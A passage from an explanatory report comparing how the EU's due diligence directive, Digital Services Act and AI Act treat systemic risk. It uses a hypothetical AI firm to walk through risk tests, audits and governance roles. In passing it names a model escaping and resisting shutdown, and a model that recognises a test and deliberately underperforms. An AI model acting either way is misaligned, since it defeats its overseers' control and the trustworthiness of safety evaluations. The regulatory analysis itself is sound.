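- the ban on unequal treatment in employment;
- the ban on environmental damage, including excessive water use, that cuts people off from safe drinking water.

If a data centre emptied a village's wells, the last of these could apply. The other two laws barely touch that kind of harm.

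FIAN (2024), a group that campaigns for the right to food, explains that a right missing from the list can still count if one of the treaties protects it. WTO Center's *Supply chain due diligence legislation of the European Union* lists three conditions that must all be met: a business must have caused the abuse, the abuse must harm an interest the treaty protects, and the company should have identified the risk in advance.

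Suppose Pellworth's chatbot gives voters the wrong polling date. The UN covenant on civil and political rights includes the right to vote, but the annex's list does not. It would be easy to show that Pellworth could have foreseen the harm, since the DSA already requires it to consider risks to elections. It would be much harder to show that a company, and not just a government, can abuse the right to vote, because the covenant binds states. No court has ruled on this.

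FIAN compares the directive with a draft UN treaty on business and human rights, which has no such list. The draft covers any harm that reduces or removes a person's ability to enjoy any internationally recognised human right. The polling-date case would be simpler under that definition, but companies would find it harder to know in advance which harms to look for.

When negotiators agreed on the CSDDD, the Council of the European Union (2024) recorded that further core ILO conventions could also be added to the list in its annex, but only once every member state has ratified them.

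The CSDDD covers harm to people anywhere in the world and sets no minimum number of victims. A single labeller in Nairobi whose employer withholds wages has suffered an adverse impact. The number of people affected matters mainly for deciding which harms Pellworth should address first.

### The DSA's wider list and narrower map

Article 34 of the DSA puts systemic risks into four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's well-being. BIICL says the wording on fundamental rights mirrors the CSDDD's. The phrasing is similar, but the DSA takes its rights from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which expressly covers personal data and consumer protection, while the CSDDD takes them from international treaties.

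The other groups cover much more than rights. If the chatbot gave German voters the wrong polling date, the Commission would not need to show a breach of anyone's right to vote, because Article 34 mentions electoral processes directly.

However, Article 34 covers systemic risks only "in the Union". If the same chatbot misled voters in Kenya, the DSA would not require Pellworth to act. The CSDDD might, if the voters could meet the three conditions.

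BIICL also notes that the DSA presumes risk from a platform's size, and calls this a contested simplification. A service with 44 million users can damage an election about as badly as one with 46 million. But size is still relevant to the harms in Article 34, most of which get worse as more people use the service.

### What "systemic" means in the AI Act

The definition in the EU AI Act's *Article 3* has three parts, and a risk must meet all of them:

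1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale across the value chain.

The examples in Recital 110 of the EU AI Act are very broad. They include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, but also disinformation, loss of privacy, discrimination, and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city or community.

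The recital makes the AI Act look similar in scope to the DSA, but the first part of the binding definition makes it look much narrower by requiring that a risk be specific to the most advanced models. Almost any chatbot of the past few years could write a job advertisement that puts women off applying. If Pellworth's model does so too, the harm is real but hard to call specific to the most advanced models.

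### Palumbo's case that the two notions coincide

In *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, Palumbo (2026) compares the two notions of systemic risk on three points and argues that they may differ very little in practice.

The DSA's list of protected interests is open, because Article 34 names some systemic risks without ruling out others. Almost any interest could also fit the AI Act's list, though it looks closed, because it includes the vague phrase "society as a whole". Some scholars would include unemployment and inequality caused by automation.

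On territory, the DSA refers to risks "in the Union", while the AI Act refers to impact "on the Union market". Palumbo doubts that this difference matters. The EU adopted both laws under its power to improve the internal market, and a risk that damages society will usually damage the market too.

Palumbo accepts that platforms and AI models spread harm differently. A platform is dangerous because many people use it, while a model can be dangerous because of what it can do, even if its developer has few customers. But Palumbo argues that the harm can still be of the same sort. Recital 118 of the AI Act supports this view, because its presumption that DSA compliance satisfies parts of the AI Act would make no sense if the two laws never covered the same risk. Palumbo's example of the overlap is Imagine, the image generator that Meta built into Facebook and Instagram.

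### Testing the argument

Palumbo argues persuasively that the two laws both protect health, security, fundamental rights and democracy. A company that tried to escape either law by arguing about the word "market" would probably fail.

But two laws can protect the same interests from different risks, and Palumbo's comparison gives too little weight to the AI Act's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. AliExpress's recommendations of illegal products were a systemic risk under the DSA, but they did not require a frontier model, so the AI Act's definition would not cover them even if AliExpress had trained one. Conversely, the fifty-person start-up whose model can help design a virus creates a systemic risk under the AI Act but has no large service for the DSA to regulate.

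Karathanasis's *AI Act and DSA* supports the same conclusion by distinguishing between the two laws. Recital 118 is evidence of difference as well as overlap, because its exception shows that lawmakers expected some risks not to coincide. The two notions overlap most for a company like Pellworth, which builds its own frontier model into a very large service, and hardly at all for a marketplace or a small developer.

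Palumbo argues more convincingly that nobody has settled when harm to individuals becomes systemic under either the DSA or the AI Act. Suppose Pellworth's 60 million users each have ten conversations a month, and the chatbot reveals a stranger's private address in one conversation out of every million. That makes 600 leaks a month. Under the CSDDD, each leak could be an adverse impact if it amounts to an unlawful interference with privacy. Under the DSA and the AI Act, someone has to decide whether 600 leaks are enough to make the harm systemic, or whether the test is something else, such as people becoming afraid to post under their own names.

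Palumbo also contrasts both laws with the CSDDD and the GDPR, which protect fundamental rights that courts have spent decades interpreting. "Civic discourse" and "public security" are vaguer and more political.

### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The Code of Practice narrows the AI Act's broad definition down to something a company can work with. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must always assess four "specified" risks:

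| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear** | Making attacks or accidents easier or more destructive, for example by helping someone design or obtain a weapon |
| **Loss of control** | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| **Cyber offence** | Enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
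| **Harmful manipulation** | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

Every other risk goes through a longer process. The signatory first lists risks the model might create for public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on the Code's examples, which include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, the environment, concentration of power and animal welfare. It then checks which of these risks have the three features in the AI Act's definition, and only those count as systemic.

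The Code also treats the four specified risks differently after companies identify them. It requires measurable capability levels for these four, but lets companies use other criteria for any other risk that such levels do not suit.

At Pellworth, the biological weapons team therefore has a fixed task for every new model, while a colleague worried about discrimination first has to persuade the company that the risk is systemic.

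### The dispute over fundamental rights

The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, put most risks to fundamental rights on an optional list. Rights groups objected that a voluntary code should not demote these risks, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers fundamental rights alongside public health and safety. The final version partly addresses this objection by requiring signatories to consider these risks, though they can still conclude that none is systemic.

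The experts who chaired the drafting gave their reasoning in the statement they published with the final Code, though they did not answer the groups directly. They described the link to frontier capabilities as the core of the definition and asked the Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to those capabilities. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and feared that the compute threshold would soon bring in hundreds of models.

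The chairs' reading of the definition is better on ordinary bias. Because any model might discriminate, a rule covering that risk would give the AI Office little information about the most advanced models, and other laws already prohibit discrimination.

But their reading doesn't justify leaving every risk to fundamental rights off the fixed list. If Pellworth's model could read all the messages sent in a country and pick out the government's critics, which weaker models could not do reliably, that would be a risk to fundamental rights *and* specific to frontier capabilities. It doesn't clearly fall under any of the four specified risks. The Code lists capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" among the sources of systemic risk, so a careful company would find this one, but a less careful company could miss it more easily than a specified risk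 such as biological weapons. Mass surveillance seems a good candidate for a fifth specified risk.

### The fundamental rights assessment in Article 27

The AI Act also has a separate assessment for people affected by high-risk systems. It applies to some of the organisations that use these systems, whether or not a frontier model is involved. The EU AI Act's *Article 27* requires it of:

- public bodies;
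- private organisations that provide public services, such as a private hospital;
- banks and insurers that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

High-risk systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

Before first using the system, the organisation must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm they might suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. It then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, and updates the assessment if the facts change.

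Ordinary private employers are not on the list of organisations that must carry out the assessment. A supermarket chain that uses AI to choose among job applicants therefore does not have to do one, even though a public university using the same tool on far fewer applicants does. If the chain is large enough for the CSDDD to apply, that directive partly fills this gap from July 2029, since hiring is part of the chain's own operations.

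The AI Omnibus delayed the application of Article 27 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as part of the wider delay for uses such as employment and credit that National Law Review describes. Under the amended text in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an organisation can refer to its GDPR assessment, or copy parts of it, where it overlaps with the assessment Article 27 requires. The AI Office must provide a template that allows this. This is a sensible way to reduce duplication, but there is no equivalent for a CSDDD assessment.

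In *AI Omnibus*, ECNL, a European civic freedoms group, criticises the delay and expects providers to rush non-compliant systems onto the market before the deadline. The exemption for existing systems makes this worse because it also covers organisations that use them. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool launched just before the deadline could therefore avoid the Article 27 assessment for years.

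### Four harms under the three laws

The table shows how the three laws apply to four harms, assuming that every duty has taken effect and that Pellworth has released the model in the EU and sells a hiring tool there.

| Harm | CSDDD | DSA, largest services | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discriminatory hiring:** a large German retailer uses Pellworth's tool, which marks down women | Yes for the retailer; doubtful for Pellworth | No | High-risk rules apply; probably not a systemic risk |
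| **Election manipulation:** the chatbot steers millions of EU voters towards one party | Doubtful, since the annex does not list the right to vote | Yes | Yes, as harmful manipulation |
| **Pathogen:** the model helps someone make a dangerous virus | Arguably, through the right to life | Only if the help comes through the designated service | Yes |
| **Loss of control:** the model escapes and cannot be shut down | Only if it threatens a protected right | Hardly at all | Yes |

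It is doubtful that due diligence law covers Pellworth's role in the hiring case, because the retailer is a customer and a customer's use of a product is outside Pellworth's chain of activities. A rejected applicant could argue that the fault lay in the tool's design, which is part of Pellworth's own operations. That argument has some force if Pellworth trained the tool on biased records, and much less if the retailer supplied those records.

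In the election case, the reason for the chatbot's behaviour matters more under the AI Act than under the DSA. The case fits the Code's description of manipulation if someone exploits the model's unusual ability to persuade people. It does not fit if the chatbot only repeats an outdated web page, but the DSA still requires Pellworth to consider the effect on the election.

The CSDDD is weak in the pathogen case because a criminal, not Pellworth, would release the virus. The directive covers harm that a company causes alone or jointly with others, and harm its business partners cause in the chain of activities, but an anonymous user is not a business partner. A supervisor would have to argue that Pellworth helped to cause the deaths by releasing a model without adequate safeguards. The AI Act does not require this argument, because its model rules are partly meant to address misuse by others.

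### Harm that all three laws cover, and harm that none does

All three laws could apply to a serious threat to privacy. For example, Pellworth's chatbot might learn to identify the author of almost any anonymous post from its style and give the name to anyone who asks. The CSDDD's annex protects privacy, and designing the chatbot is part of Pellworth's own operations. Article 34 of the DSA covers private life and personal data. If only the most advanced models can do this reliably, and other firms' products spread the ability, the risk also meets the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Pellworth would have to examine the risk three times, considering people anywhere in the world for the CSDDD and people in the EU for the DSA.

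The three laws barely cover the greenhouse gases from training the model. The AI Act requires Pellworth to document how much energy the model uses but not to reduce it, and emissions from a data centre are not specific to what a model can do, as a systemic risk under the Act must be. Nor do they come from the search service in the sense meant by Article 34 of the DSA. The CSDDD's annex lists no climate treaty, and Omnibus I removed the separate duty to adopt a climate transition plan.

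Some discrimination falls outside all three laws as well. If a bank in Brazil uses Pellworth's model to refuse loans to people from poor districts, the CSDDD does not cover those decisions, because the bank is Pellworth's customer. The DSA does not apply because the harm is outside the EU and does not involve the chatbot. The decisions are not a systemic risk under the AI Act, since a much weaker model could have made them. The applicants' best hope under EU law would be to show that Pellworth had built the bias into the model.

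## How human rights due diligence differs from regulatory risk management

Two laws can cover the same harm but require a company to examine it in different ways. The CSDDD follows the method of human rights due diligence, which starts with the people who might be hurt. The Code of Practice starts with what an AI model can do, and the DSA starts with how an online service works. Pellworth could do one of these assessments well and still miss a problem that another would have revealed.

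### The six steps of due diligence

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights tell companies to assess the harm they may do, act on what they find, track the results and communicate them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sets out the process in six steps. Its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) applies the steps to AI and matches them to articles of the CSDDD:

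| Step | What the company does | CSDDD |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Embed** | Adopts a policy and makes people in the company responsible for it | Art. 7 |
| **2. Identify and assess** | Looks for harm broadly, then studies the worst risks in depth | Arts. 8, 9 |
| **3. Cease, prevent and mitigate** | Stops harmful activities and reduces future risks | Arts. 10, 11 |
| **4. Track** | Checks whether its measures work | Arts. 14, 15 |
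| **5. Communicate** | Reports what it found and did | Art. 16 |
| **6. Remedy** | Puts right the harm it caused or contributed to | Art. 12 |

A company works on all six steps at once and keeps repeating them. The OECD's own standards are voluntary, unlike the CSDDD.

### Ranking harm by severity

The OECD uses severity to decide which harms a company should deal with first, and judges it by three criteria. Scale is how grave the harm is, as when an AI system helps decide the length of prison sentences. Scope is how many people it affects, as when a biased welfare system cancels payments to thousands of families. The third criterion is whether anyone can undo the harm, which may be impossible if a chatbot advises someone to hurt themselves.

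The company also considers how likely each harm is, but the OECD has no formula for combining likelihood with severity. The lack of a formula matters most for rare disasters. Suppose that each year Pellworth faces a 90% chance that 50 labellers will develop an anxiety disorder, and a 1-in-10,000 chance that its model will cause an accident that kills a million people. The expected yearly harm is 45 cases of anxiety (0.9 × 50) and 100 deaths (0.0001 × 1,000,000). A manager who ranked the risks by likelihood alone would rank the accident below the anxiety disorders.

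The OECD expects the company to monitor both risks and be ready to respond to whichever it considers more significant. The UN principles give more weight to severity. Under Principle 24, which doesn't mention likelihood, companies should begin with the most severe harms, or those that delay would make irreversible. On paper, then, companies doing due diligence should take the risk of a rare catastrophe very seriously.

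### Causing, contributing and being linked

What a company must do about a harm depends on how it is involved:

- If it causes the harm itself, it must stop and provide a remedy. In one of the OECD's examples, a developer trains a model on its users' private data without properly informing them, and the model then leaks the data.
- If it contributes to harm that someone else causes, it must end its contribution, remedy its share and press the others to change. The contribution has to be substantial.
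- If a business partner causes harm that is directly linked to the company's products, the company must press the partner to act but does not have to provide the remedy itself.

For AI companies, the hard distinction is between contributing to a harm and being linked to it. In another OECD example, a firm sells staff-monitoring software to a warehouse operator that has reportedly been fined for illegal union-busting, and the operator uses it to find and dismiss union organisers. The seller contributes to the harm because the software's intended use made abuse likely, the design lacked safeguards and the customer had a bad record. If a university instead obtains the same software for a productivity study and secretly monitors its own staff, the OECD says the seller does not contribute, because it had no reason to expect this.

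A company's involvement in a harm can also change. A firm that buys a labelled dataset is at first only linked to the mental harm suffered by the people who labelled it. If it keeps buying and does nothing about the harm, it may start contributing to it.

Article 12 of the CSDDD differs slightly on when remedy is required. It requires a company to remedy harm that it causes alone or jointly with others, but not harm that only a business partner causes.

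### Consultation and remedy

Under the OECD's guidance, a company should give the people it may affect truthful and complete information, and let them comment before it makes major decisions. A company with hundreds of AI systems cannot do this for each one. It may consult people about its work in general and keep product-by-product consultation for high-risk uses.

Remedy is meant to return people to the position they would have been in without the harm. The OECD lists money, medical care, legal help, apologies and steps to prevent a repeat, including shutting the AI system down.

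The OECD says other frameworks cover consultation and remedy less thoroughly. Its own comparison supports this claim for remedy, where it lists no article of the AI Act and only Article 14 of the DSA, which concerns a service's terms and conditions.

### The OECD's AI guidance and the UN's B-Tech project

The OECD published its AI guidance on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance covers companies that supply data, computing power or money for AI, companies that develop it, and ordinary businesses that use it.

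The OECD's due diligence guidance for responsible AI does not give a definitive list of AI's risks, so that it will not go out of date. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, calls this a serious gap but still finds the guidance useful. The criticism has some force for cyberattacks, because the guidance's examples of high-risk uses include help with biological weapons but not with hacking.

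The UN Human Rights Office has run a similar effort, the B-Tech project, since 2019. Its most relevant publication for AI developers, *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use*, explains that a company can cause or contribute to harm even when someone else is using its product. B-Tech has also published three papers on generative AI, including a classification of the harm it can do to human rights, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*.

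In July 2026, B-Tech was still working on a guide to due diligence for individual products, according to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026). Such a guide could bring due diligence closer to the Code's model-by-model approach. At a B-Tech panel that month, speakers complained that companies often finish due diligence before a product reaches Africa, Asia or Latin America, without considering local laws, data or working conditions. Pria Chetty, who leads Research ICT Africa, suggested writing human rights requirements into the technical specifications that product teams already use. This is practical because engineers are much more likely to follow a specification than a separate policy.

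The UN Human Rights Office also reported in 2026 on what governments should do. According to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, one recommendation is that states should not use certain AI systems, or should ban them, if they can't effectively reduce serious risks. This sets a clearer point at which to stop than most of the advice for companies.

### Whether AI companies use the method

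Large technology companies have at least discussed human rights due diligence. OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech presents the Tech Company Community of Practice (CoP)* (2021) lists twelve participants, including Google, Microsoft, Apple and Facebook, in a group that shares experience of applying the UN principles. The list is now five years old and does not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

The UN Global Compact's *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2026) describes an unnamed software company that uses due diligence in decisions throughout a product's life. The OECD cites a 2023 benchmark in which 47 of 150 digital companies had published AI principles, but publishing principles is much easier than changing a product. None of this evidence shows that a frontier developer has delayed or altered a model because of human rights due diligence.

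### The Code's cycle: set a limit, test, decide

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company starts by writing a framework for managing systemic risk. For each of the Code's four specified risks, which include cyber offence, the company defines measurable "tiers" based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. In the framework, the company also lists the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when its models will reach the next tier.

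During development, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen, such as after a certain amount of training. Before release, it goes through a full cycle:

1. It identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios of how each could happen.
2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, studying past incidents and estimating how likely and severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the results with its tiers, adding a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
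4. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again.

Once the company finds the risk acceptable, it writes a Model Report explaining its decision to proceed. It normally sends the report to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. For its most capable models, it usually has to update the report at least every six months.

CSET slightly overstates the case when it says that fixing the tiers in advance stops a company from loosening them just before a release. The Code lets a company revise its framework if it keeps the framework state of the art, records the reasons and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days. A company under commercial pressure could still try to raise a limit, but the AI Office would have a record of the change and could question it.

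### The DSA's cycle: assess, mitigate, audit

The DSA schedules risk assessments more by the calendar than by the stage of a model's development. Each year, a very large platform or search engine must assess how severe and probable each risk is, and how its algorithms, content moderation, terms, advertising and use of data affect those risks. Recital 79 suggests considering how many people a harm could affect and how hard it would be to reverse, so severity in this sense is not unique to human rights due diligence.

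The company then chooses its measures. The yearly audit ends in an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Within three months of receiving the audit report, the company must publish it with its risk assessment and its measures, though it may remove confidential information. The Code requires less disclosure, since a company must publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

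The DSA has no equivalent of the Code's tiers, so neither the company nor the Commission has to set in advance a level of risk at which a feature must not launch. Audits also come late, because if a company adds a harmful feature just after one audit, nearly a year may pass before the next.

### A model that helps with cyberattacks

Suppose Pellworth plans to release a new model in the EU in 2030, both to business customers and in its chatbot. It recruits 40 people with modest computer skills and has them try to break into a copy of a hospital's network. Of the 20 who use ordinary tools, 4 succeed, compared with 13 of the 20 who also use the model. The model has raised the success rate from 20% to 65%.

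Because the groups are small, the true difference could be quite different. The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is:

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.27

The true figure could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 72 points.

### What the Code would make of the test

Suppose that, under Pellworth's framework, a model must not raise the success rate by more than 50 points. The measured result is below this limit, but the Code requires a safety margin that reflects the test's uncertainty. Pellworth therefore uses the top of the range, 72 points, and decides that the risk is unacceptable.

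It then blocks requests for attack code and gives the strongest features only to security firms it has checked. In a new test, 20 more people use the model and try to get around these safeguards, and 6 succeed. The difference is now 10 points, with a margin of error of about 27, so the top of the range is 37. Pellworth can release the model. In practice its margin should be larger, to allow for criminals who are better than the testers at getting around the safeguards.

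If Pellworth had set its limit at 80 points, the original model would have passed without safeguards. Pellworth would have had to justify that limit to the AI Office, but the choice of limit can still matter as much as the quality of the test.

The Model Report would record the test results, how Pellworth ran the tests, at least five random samples of the model's output from each test, and the reasons for going ahead. Pellworth would normally need independent evaluators too. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, makes exceptions if the model is about as safe as one that already complies or if the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code mentions community consultations and interviews with ordinary people only as examples of ways to gather information, so Pellworth would not have to speak to any patients.

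### What due diligence would add

A human rights team would start with the hospital, where an attack could delay operations, expose medical records and leave nurses without the information they need. The team would record how severe each harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be reversed. For example, the hospital can reschedule a check-up but can't make leaked psychiatric notes private again.

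The team would consult patients' groups, hospital staff and their unions, who might explain that losing access to medication records for an hour is more dangerous than losing the appointment system for a week. The break-in test would not reveal this, because it counts every successful attack equally.

Next, the team would consider Pellworth's involvement. If Pellworth released the original model after seeing the test results, an attack would look a lot like the OECD's monitoring software example, where the seller could foresee abuse and failed to design against it. If Pellworth had added strong safeguards, the case that it contributed to the harm would be much weaker. The CSDDD is harder to apply here than the OECD's guidance, because an anonymous attacker is not a business partner.

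Due diligence sets no minimum test score for release. The OECD says that when significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already happening, a company should stop developing and deploying the system until it can manage the risk. But it also calls due diligence a standard of improvement, not perfection. Pellworth's managers could therefore cite the OECD to justify either delaying a release or going ahead with it.

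### What the DSA would add

The DSA assessment would cover the model as part of the chatbot, which could reveal a danger that the laboratory test missed. Because the chatbot can search the web, it might find the names of a hospital's IT staff and the outdated software they use, then help an attacker write convincing emails to them. Pellworth could respond by changing how the chatbot handles searches about named employees.

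Recital 90 says companies should involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society "where appropriate". Pellworth might have to finish the assessment before launch, but it would not need anyone's approval. In an urgent case, the Commission could order interim measures, but only after opening proceedings and finding signs of a breach.

| | Due diligence | Code of Practice | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
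| **Main record** | Severity of each harm, and Pellworth's involvement | Test results, safety margin and reasons for release | Yearly assessment, measures and audit |
| **Whom Pellworth consults** | Patients, hospital staff and their representatives | Independent evaluators, with exceptions; affected people are optional | Affected groups and experts "where appropriate" |
| **What could stop release** | Pellworth's judgement that it can't manage severe harm | A risk above Pellworth's own limit | No fixed limit; interim measures in urgent cases |
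| **After an attack** | A remedy, if Pellworth caused or contributed to the harm | A report to the AI Office and corrective measures | Further measures to reduce the risk |

The Code partly covers remedy. If the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital, Pellworth would have to send the AI Office an initial report within two days of learning of its model's role. The report must identify the victims, and the Code treats an incident as resolved only once the company has taken steps to put right the harm, "if possible". But the Code does not require Pellworth to ask the patients what they need or to pay them anything.

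### Harm below the limit

After Pellworth adds its safeguards, the Code treats the remaining risk as acceptable, but some people will still suffer from it. Suppose criminals attempt 200 attacks on European hospitals each year, all of them use the model, and it raises their success rate by 10 percentage points, as in the second test. Then 20 more attacks would succeed each year.

The Code still requires Pellworth to monitor the model and report serious incidents. Due diligence goes further, because a company is supposed to address lesser harms once it has dealt with the worst ones. The OECD also suggests setting risk tolerance thresholds, so the two approaches partly overlap. But it uses those thresholds to decide which risks need a closer look, not to declare any remaining harm acceptable.

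Due diligence has a limitation here too. *Applying the UNGPs to Technology*, by BSR, a group that advises companies on sustainability, notes that human rights assessments usually cover one company, although solutions often work better across a whole sector. If Pellworth's safeguards just send criminals to a rival's model, Pellworth's assessment will look better while hospitals remain as exposed as before. The Code handles this slightly better because it encourages companies to study similar models and share testing methods.

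### Disasters with no past victims

Due diligence works best when people can describe what has happened to them. A data labeller can explain which images cause nightmares, and a union can say how often an employer withholds pay. Nobody can give such an account of a harm that hasn't happened yet, such as a pandemic that an AI model helped to start. The OECD's two examples of likely harm are also biased towards past experience. One is based on numerous reports that people have misused similar systems, and the other on reports of violent content from 20% of a chatbot's users.

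Human rights due diligence can also address harm that hasn't happened yet. The OECD suggests consulting independent experts when a company can't consult affected people directly, and it also recommends exercises to foresee risks. Pellworth could consult epidemiologists and hospital emergency planners in place of future victims. But a team that relies mainly on complaints and interviews will probably spend most of its time on harm that has already happened.

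The Code is much better suited to rare disasters. It requires scenarios for harm that has never occurred, counts near misses as evidence, and calls for precautions where the science is incomplete. But its tests are most useful for dangers that somebody has anticipated. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which the Code mentions in its definition of deception. The Code therefore requires some open-ended testing for unexpected dangers, though companies cannot know how many they have missed.

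The DSA has the weakest method for such disasters because its yearly cycle suits harm that builds up over time and leaves traces in a service's data, like the scam advertisements on Facebook. A single user who gets help with a virus might leave only one conversation among billions.

Pellworth could improve its Code assessment by consulting the people at risk before it sets its limits, as in due diligence. If hospital staff said they most feared losing medication records, Pellworth's next test could measure how much the model helps an attacker reach those records, with a stricter limit than for the appointment system. The Code already allows this kind of consultation and could require it for risks where the likely victims are easy to find.

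## Who inside the company is responsible

Someone at Pellworth has to set the limits for its tests, decide whether a model has passed and tell the chief executive when it hasn't. The DSA has strict rules about who does this kind of work. The Code of Practice has a fuller plan for assigning it, but signing the Code is voluntary. The CSDDD leaves nearly all of this to the company and national law.

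### The DSA's compliance function

Article 41 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the largest platforms and search engines to have a compliance function independent of their operations. The compliance officers must ensure that the company identifies its systemic risks and takes effective measures against them. They also organise the yearly audit, advise staff and deal with the Commission.

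The head of the function is an independent senior manager who reports directly to the "management body", meaning the people who direct the company, usually its board. The head can warn the management body about risks and breaches, and the company can't remove the head without that body's approval. The management body must also approve and review the company's risk strategies at least once a year, take an active part in decisions about risk, and provide enough resources.

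Much of this wording comes from EU banking law. A bank can remove its head of risk only with the approval of the management body "in its supervisory function", meaning the people who oversee the executives. Article 41 leaves out that phrase, so if executives dominate the management body, the people who receive an unwelcome warning may also vote on removing whoever gave it. The GDPR forbids a company to dismiss or penalise data protection officers for doing their job, but Article 41 has no such rule.

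It also does not give the head of compliance a veto. If Pellworth's head of compliance objected to the chatbot's memory feature, the chief executive could still launch it and risk the Commission later finding a breach.

### The Code's four roles

The AI Act's own rules for models do not mention boards or compliance officers. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) fills this gap for companies that sign it, by dividing responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. At Pellworth, they might look like this:

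- a committee of the board oversees how the company manages risk;
- the heads of research and product manage the risks that their own work creates;
- a chief risk officer, who may not also run research or product development, supports and monitors them;
- the head of internal audit tells the board whether the system works.

A signatory that follows this pattern, adapted to its risks, counts as having met this part of the Code. It may choose a different structure instead. Small companies can make one board member responsible for oversight, so a fifty-person start-up wouldn't need a committee.

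Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Even a safety team with a senior head can't test a model without computing time.

The Code is weaker on staff who raise concerns. It commits signatories to a "healthy risk culture" and lists possible signs of one, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to speak up. The same list includes not retaliating against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities, so non-retaliation is an example of good practice and not a separate commitment.

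### Directors' duties under the CSDDD

Article 7 of the CSDDD requires a due diligence policy. The policy must include a code of conduct for the company, its subsidiaries and its business partners, and describe how the company puts due diligence into practice. The directive does not require a compliance officer or give the board any particular task.

The Commission's 2022 proposal would have made directors responsible for setting up and overseeing due diligence, but lawmakers removed that provision. Directors' duties therefore depend on national company law. For Pellworth, that means the law of the American state where it has its registered office, even though a German authority will supervise its due diligence.

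National due diligence laws can go further. Germany's 2021 law, as originally passed, required companies to decide who monitors their risk management, for example a human rights officer. Senior managers had to find out about that person's work at least once a year. Keeping a rule like this would be an easy way for Germany to make sure that somebody at Pellworth is in charge.

| | DSA | Code of Practice | CSDDD |
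|---|---|---|---|
| **Who runs the process** | Compliance officers and their head | Four roles, from operational managers to the board | The company decides |
| **Independence** | From operational functions | In the standard pattern, the executive who monitors risk can't also run research or products | No rule |
| **Board's task** | Approve and review risk strategies every year; take part in decisions | Oversee risk management and resources | None in the directive |
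| **Removing the head** | Needs the management body's approval | No rule | No rule |
| **Legal force** | Binding | Voluntary way to show compliance | Binding through national law from July 2029 |

### What auditors found

Only the DSA's rules have a public audit record. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services and shows very good results for compliance functions. Between 88% and 96% of the opinions on each paragraph of Article 41 were positive, and all the negative ones concerned a single platform. KPMG audits some of these services itself, so it is not a neutral judge of the system.

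Yet 19 of the same 23 services received a negative opinion overall. One breach is enough for a negative opinion, and X received its opinion because of the Commission's open investigations, not a breach that the auditor had found. Even so, a good result on Article 41 doesn't mean that a company obeys the rest of the law.

In X's *Independent Audit* (2024), FTI Consulting gave X a positive conclusion on the paragraph that requires the compliance function to have sufficient authority, and elsewhere called the function "suitably empowered". Yet FTI also wrote that it was unclear whether the function had enough authority, because other departments had repeatedly been slow to answer its requests. FTI suggested that those departments might still be adapting to the new law.

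FTI's audit concluded that X's compliance officers met their duties, which include ensuring that X has effective measures against systemic risk, but it also found those measures ineffective. It could reach both conclusions because it checked whether X had assigned the duties to the officers, which is much easier to establish than whether their work had any effect.

FTI had more doubts about X's management. X had blacked out parts of the documents on how it approved its risk assessment, so the auditors couldn't tell how far senior managers had been involved. X also provided no evidence about resources. FTI did not find a breach, but it recommended that X keep full minutes of its risk reviews.

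According to Deloitte, the duty to approve and review risk strategies every year had one of the two best results in the first round of audits. For X, FTI's detailed explanation covers only the company's late submission of the required documents to the Commission, which is poor evidence that anyone on the board had read them.

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that X then refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and hired another auditor, BDO. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) contains no negative conclusion on Article 41. X had set up its compliance function only in 2023, so the function may have improved between the two audits, but the change of auditor makes their results hard to compare. The problem extends beyond X and Article 41. Zornetta (2026) studied the audit reports of nineteen services and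 found significant difficulties in how auditors checked platforms' transparency.

### How AI developers divide the work

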